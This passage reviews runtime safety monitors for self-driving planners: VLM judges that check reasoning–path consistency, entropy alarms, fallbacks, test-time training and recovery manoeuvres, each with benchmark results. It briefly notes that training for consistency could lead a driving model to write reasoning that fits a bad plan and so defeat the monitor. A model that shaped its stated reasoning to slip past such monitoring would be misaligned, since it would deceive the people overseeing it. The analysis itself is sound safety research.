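With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, 18 of the 25 alarms were for safe plans. A better judge would hardly change this, because 19 of the 26 mismatches that humans identified also involved safe plans. The monitor caught seven of the nine unsafe plans, but with so few cases, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

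The test also left out eight unsafe plans because their reasoning was unreliable. In one example the team gives of unreliable reasoning, Alpamayo proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. A path that followed this proposal would pass a consistency check. In a real car, another program would have to detect unreliable reasoning before the consistency check, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

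Conformal calibration could also limit missed mismatches here, but it would cause many false alarms. With 26 mismatched pairs and a target miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 25th lowest consistency score. For the lane-aware monitor with Claude Opus 5.5, this would flag scores up to 3 and raise about 17 false alarms among the 74 matching pairs. A 5% target would flag scores up to 4 and raise about 50. The guarantee would cover only mismatches, so it would not limit how many unsafe plans the monitor misses.

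### Whether the reasoning affects the path

A mismatch is easier to interpret if the driving model uses its reasoning to plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four driving models do this by rewriting their reasoning and measuring how much their paths changed. Replacing Alpamayo 1.5's decision with a different one moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking the camera images moved it by 3.28 metres. For another model, ORION, replacing the decision had no more effect than rewording.

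They also found that Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. However, they judged direction by which side the path ended on, without accounting for the lane, so a left nudge on a right-hand bend could count as a contradiction, as it did for the basic judges. The true agreement is probably higher. Yu and colleagues' annotators found a match in 74 of 100 reliable cases, though these covered all kinds of manoeuvre.

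A consistency monitor can work even if the model's written reasoning doesn't determine its path. Both depend on how the model interprets the scene, so a mismatch between them may show that this interpretation is unstable. But if the reasoning and the path are only weakly connected, many mismatches will be harmless, as most were in Yu and colleagues' data.

Developers can train a model so that its reasoning matches its actions more often. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give justifications that didn't fit their actions. Training for consistency reduced this mismatch and made the paths only about 5% less accurate. But such training could also make a consistency monitor less useful if the model learns to write reasoning that fits its plan even when the plan is bad.

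A very simple check can fail because it never finds a conflict. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 16 simulated routes to test a monitor that checked whether the car's movement conflicted with the instructed direction. Its conflict rules never triggered. The safety layer that contained the monitor still limited the car's controls. This cut evasive manoeuvres short and lowered the driving score when the team combined the layer with more detailed text descriptions of the scene.

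### Thirty seconds to check a six-second plan

Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds in Yu and colleagues' set-up. They measured how long the lane-aware judges took to check one, not counting the time needed to prepare the lane data and the prompt:

| Judge | Median time per plan |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.102 s |

Qwen3.5-4B, running on a data-centre graphics card, finished long after the 6.4-second plan would have ended. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took more than half of the plan's duration. Both spent most of their time generating intermediate reasoning before giving a score. Jev 1.14 nearly kept up, even over a network connection, but it had the most false alarms of the four lane-aware judges. The team reports no running time for Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, because they ran it in batches.

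Consecutive plans overlap for several seconds, so a car may not need to check every one. The team also tried raising an alarm only when the judge flagged two plans in a row. With Qwen3.5-4B, on the 92 pairs with enough earlier plans, this reduced false alarms from about 16 to 2, but it also reduced the number of mismatches caught from 22 to 15 out of 25.

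## After the alarm: fallback or adapting the planner

An alarm makes driving safer only if the car's response is better than the plan it replaces. Most of the tests described so far scored alarms on recordings, so there was no response to judge. One exception was Guerin and colleagues' emergency-braking scenario, where stopping prevented half of the accidents but reduced driving time by 80%.

The usual response to an alarm is a fallback layer, a program that replaces the planned path with a cautious one prepared in advance. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) compares this with adjusting the planner's weights while the car drives, which leaves the planner in control. Both responses use the same measure of uncertainty.

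### Entropy over five directions

The planner in these tests, Hydra-MDP, chooses from a fixed set of 8,192 paths. It scores every path for the current scene, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. If paths in several directions score well, the planner's choice is uncertain.

The entropy of all 8,192 scores would measure this badly because many of the paths are nearly identical. A planner that is sure about driving straight ahead still gives good scores to a large number of almost straight paths. Cluster entropy therefore groups the paths by direction:

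1. Draw 100 paths at random, favouring those that score well on average over many scenes.
2. Pick five of them as reference paths: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. Assign each of the 100 paths to the nearest reference path, and add up the scores in each group.
4. Divide each sum by the total to get five shares, p₁ to p₅, and compute H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is zero when one direction has the whole score, and ln 5, or about 1.61, when all five have equal shares. Sima and colleagues treat a value above 0.8, half the maximum, as a sign of possible failure. With invented shares for two scenes:

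| | Sharp left | Slight left | Forward | Slight right | Sharp right | H | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.53 | No |
| Roundabout | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.18 | Yes |

High entropy may just reflect equally safe options. Adding up the scores also lets a group with many mediocre paths outweigh one with a few good paths, so the entropy depends partly on which 100 paths the program happens to draw.

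### A driving score that rewards standing still

Sima and colleagues tested their method on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For each of 12,146 test frames, the planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulation moves the car along it. The path then gets a score called PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. These two terms multiply the rest of the score, so a crash can reduce a path's score to zero. TTC (time to collision) measures whether the car always stays at least a second away from hitting something at its current velocity. C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

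A car that stands still safely gets full marks for everything except progress. Its score is (5·100 + 2·100)/12, or 58.3 out of 100.

### How many failures the entropy flags

Sima and colleagues counted a frame as a failure in the failure test if the planned path had a PDMS of zero. They compared cluster entropy with three other measures. KL divergence measures how much the planner's separate scores, such as those for collisions and progress, differ on which paths are good. Full entropy uses the 100 paths without grouping them, and semantic entropy groups them by their predicted scores instead of their direction.

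| Measure | Failures flagged | Accuracy | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 41.3% | 68.3% | 27% |
| Full entropy | 61.7% | 70.4% | 28% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 72.2% | 26% |
| Cluster entropy | 62.8% | 73.6% | 24% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the share of frames that were failures, 15.6%. Cluster entropy flagged about 30% of all frames, and about a third of those alarms were right. This is well above chance but only slightly better than the other two entropy measures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 84.4% accurate, and one that always raised one would have an F3 of 0.65, higher than cluster entropy's 0.57.

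A stricter threshold doesn't seem to help much. Sima and colleagues tried five thresholds for semantic entropy, from 0.2 to 1.4. As the threshold rose, the share of failures flagged fell from 75% to 11%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed between about 25% and 32%.

The 15.6% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the planner's published average PDMS of 90.3, because the average could not exceed 84.4 if 15.6% of frames scored zero. The planner's collision and off-road scores imply that at most about 4% of frames scored zero. The failure test may have used different frames or a different definition of failure. If the failure rate were 4% and the detection rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

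### Why the fallback lowered the score

The planner alone had a PDMS of 90.3 and a progress score of 86.5. The table shows what happened with each response:

| Measure | Progress, fallback | PDMS, fallback | Progress, updated weights | PDMS, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.6 | 63.1 | 86.0 | 91.5 |
| Full entropy | 13.2 | 65.9 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 10.4 | 65.3 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
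| Cluster entropy | 8.2 | 64.2 | 85.9 | 92.6 |

The fallback made the paths safer. With cluster entropy, the collision score rose from 98.4 to 99.7 and the off-road score from 97.8 to 99.5. But the car hardly moved, and its PDMS was close to the 58.3 that a stationary car gets.

The car's lack of movement is probably due to how the team chose the fallback paths. They took the 20 paths with the highest average PDMS, and after an alarm the car followed the one closest to its original plan. Choosing by the average favours very slow paths, because a path on which the car barely moves scores about 58 in almost any scene, while a faster one scores 95 in some scenes and zero in many others.

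Sima and colleagues conclude that the fallback does more harm the more failures a measure flags. This holds for the three entropy measures, where the PDMS falls from 65.9 to 64.2 as the share of failures flagged rises. KL divergence is an exception, as it flagged the fewest failures but had the lowest PDMS.

Stopping at an alarm gains 58 points on a frame that would have scored zero, and loses 37 on one that would have scored 95, about the human average. Stopping therefore raises the average score only if more than about 39% of alarms are right. With a third of alarms right and 30% of frames flagged, stopping at every alarm should have lowered it by roughly two points.

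The actual loss was 26 points, so the fallback must have been active much more often than the failure test suggests. Average progress fell to 8.2, but replacing 30% of the plans could not have lowered it below about 56, even if the replacement paths made no progress. The result therefore mostly shows how much a nearly permanent fallback hurts performance. A fallback that slowed the car within its lane, and only after an alarm, might have done much better.

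### Changing the planner's weights on the road

The alternative is test-time training, which means adjusting a network after deployment, without labels. Centaur computes how the cluster entropy H depends on the weights θ, averages this gradient over the last four frames, and takes one small step that lowers H:

θ_new = θ − η · average(∂H/∂θ)

The step size η is 0.0001. Only the part of the network that scores the paths changes, while the layers that process the sensor data stay fixed.

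Lowering the entropy can improve the planner's choice when the top-scoring path is an outlier. Suppose one slight-left path scores 0.95, the other 19 in its group score 0.3, and all 20 slight-right paths score 0.8. The planner picks the outlier. The left group's scores sum to 6.65 and the right group's to 16, so lowering the entropy favours the right group and should reduce the outlier's score along with the rest of its group. In one roundabout, the original planner chose a path to the left, into oncoming traffic, while the updated planner turned right.

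With cluster entropy, the update raised the PDMS from 90.3 to 92.6, about halfway to the human drivers' 94.8. Most of the gain came from the time-to-collision score, which rose from 93.9 to 98.0, while the progress score barely changed. The choice of entropy measure may matter less than the table suggests. Over three training runs on a later version of the benchmark, cluster entropy averaged 92.10 (standard deviation 0.33) and semantic entropy 91.87 (0.19).

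The gain was larger on navsafe, a set of 229 difficult frames that the team picked from the same test data. The published overall score rose from 56 to 74. Neither figure matches an average of the ten category scores, but averaging those scores also gives a gain of 20 points or more. Scores rose from 33 to 77 on roundabouts, which had only seven frames, and fell from 72 to 59 on scenes where the car had to yield, which had only eleven. The comparison also favours Centaur, because the team began its search by sorting the clips by how well a leading planner did on them, citing Hydra-MDP. When frames are picked partly because one planner did badly on them, any change can easily look like an improvement.

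With semantic entropy, the update moderately increased the average time per frame, from 244 to about 312 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Updating only on frames with high entropy reduced this to 280 milliseconds and lowered the PDMS from 91.8 to 91.3. When the alarm is used to trigger these updates, a false alarm adds a fraction of a second of computing time instead of stopping the car.

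### When the planner is sure and wrong

Test-time training can't help much when the planner confidently gives a bad path a high score. In one of Sima and colleagues' examples, the update raised the off-road scores of two sharp-left paths, but not enough to overtake the original choice, so the plan stayed the same. An alarm based on entropy would not have gone off for a confident mistake either. The update can also make the planner more confident in a wrong direction, because H doesn't measure which direction is right. A car that used both fallback and test-time training would need to check for an alarm before the update, since the update lowers H whether or not the plan improves.

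The later paper *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reduces the entropy of the network's perception outputs, but also compares the position the network predicted one frame earlier with the car's actual position. If an update makes the old prediction worse, the system undoes the update. With heavy image noise, this lowered the collision rate of the planner UniAD from 0.95% without adaptation to 0.72%, compared with 0.29% on clean images. Without the undo step, the rate was 0.96%.

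These figures come from recordings in which a human was driving, so the "actual position" is where a good driver went. On the road, the car would be following its own plan, so its position would match the prediction even if the plan was bad, and the check would lose much of its value. Fang and colleagues describe a closed-loop case in which the adapted car avoided a sideswipe, but one case isn't enough to show whether the check remains useful when the car drives itself.

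*DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the planner on known failures instead of lowering entropy. The system stores scenes where the planner did badly, along with an expert's path. When the car meets a scene with a similar road layout or similar traffic, the system briefly trains the planner on the stored examples. This can correct a confident mistake if the developers have already found a similar one. The system reached a PDMS of 94.1, which is higher than Centaur's score, but the two also use different planners, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the memory.

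### A fallback with several steps

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two monitors and intermediate steps between normal driving and a near standstill.

The function monitor compares the objects that several perception networks detect within a "safe zone", an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering and braking distance. If one network's detections differ from the majority's, the car continues with only the other networks. The anomaly monitor uses an autoencoder or a similar network to check whether the camera image is unfamiliar. If it is, the car switches to a simpler program that groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The car can then drive on under restrictions or stop, and a remote operator can take over if the car can't resolve the problem.

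The team tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. For the function monitor, they put a box on the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network found no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, there was no majority to determine which one to ignore.

In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the road. The car stopped and recorded the scene. After the perception network was retrained on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Aslam and colleagues don't describe what the car did in this retest, and the missing alarm is an improvement only if the planner now brakes for the person. The retest also used the same scene as the retraining.

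In these tests, the monitors were used on a real car and it stopped, which few studies of monitors can show. But the tests produced no failure or false-alarm rates, and the team tested each monitor separately. The team has not yet validated the switch to the lidar program, which could avoid the drawback of Centaur's fallback. A person lying down may not fit a cylinder meant for pedestrians, so this simpler program could have trouble with the same scene that activates it.

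### Braking in a simulator that reacts

NAVSIM is partway between replaying a recording and driving for real. It scores a replacement path over four seconds, but other traffic still follows the recording. The next test frame starts from where the human driver was, so a car that stops never has to start moving again. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions determine what it meets next, so the test includes the consequences of an unnecessary stop.

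*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator on ordinary routes and on matching routes with unexpected hazards, such as animals or a blocked lane. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other infractions. A route counts as successful if it has no collision, traffic violation or timeout.

The planner, SparseDriveV2, also scores many candidate paths. One monitor combined the entropy of its 32 best scores with the gap between the top two, and slowed the car after three high readings in a row. Another braked whenever the car broke rules for safe distances. These are the results on 160 routes:

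| Added to the planner | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Braking at unsafe distances | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Braking at high uncertainty | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

With the uncertainty monitor, the car succeeded on 74 routes instead of 102, although its driving score rose slightly. The driving score alone doesn't reflect this drop because it gives credit for unfinished routes. A car that stalls after 90% of a route and times out still gets 63 points.

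The monitor also missed dangers. In one scene with a pedestrian, the warning was too brief to trigger braking, and the car hit the pedestrian. In another, with animals crossing, the monitor never triggered. The safe-distance rule did request braking for the animals, but the program that chose between the original plan and the braking plan scored the original higher, so the car rejected the braking plan.

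### Getting the car moving again

AutoAgent0 checks each planned path with a score adapted from PDMS. If every path fails, a vision-language model uses the camera images to pick one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. A program generates several versions of the manoeuvre and checks them with the same score. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and tries again. After three unsuccessful calls in total, the car falls back on braking.

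The team added the parts one at a time, on 200 routes:

| System | Driving score | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checks and braking | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection too | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres too | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Path checks and braking prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but fewer routes succeeded because the car had no way to continue after rejecting a bad plan. The recovery manoeuvres solved much of that problem but nearly tripled collisions compared with the row above. Which version is better depends on how many more completed journeys a developer thinks would justify an extra collision.

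Making the path check stricter reduced collisions but caused more timeouts. On a sample of 34 routes, the strictest threshold led to no collisions and 12 timeouts, while the team's chosen threshold led to about two collisions and two timeouts. The team chose that threshold using routes from the same benchmark that produced the main results, so it might not suit other roads.

Some of AutoAgent0's advantage comes from better perception. It detects objects with BridgeDrive, a driving model that also uses lidar, plus extra modules trained in CARLA. BridgeDrive on its own succeeded on 85.0% of the routes, slightly more than SparseDriveV2 with the full AutoAgent0. Adding AutoAgent0 to BridgeDrive raised its success rate to 90.3%. This gain is smaller than SparseDriveV2's, but it is a fairer measure of what the checks and manoeuvres contribute.

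The simulator also pauses while the vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, which takes a median of 4.2 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 56 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results don't show that the car would be protected during such a delay, and that a real car would need a separate, faster safety system to control it until the model responds.
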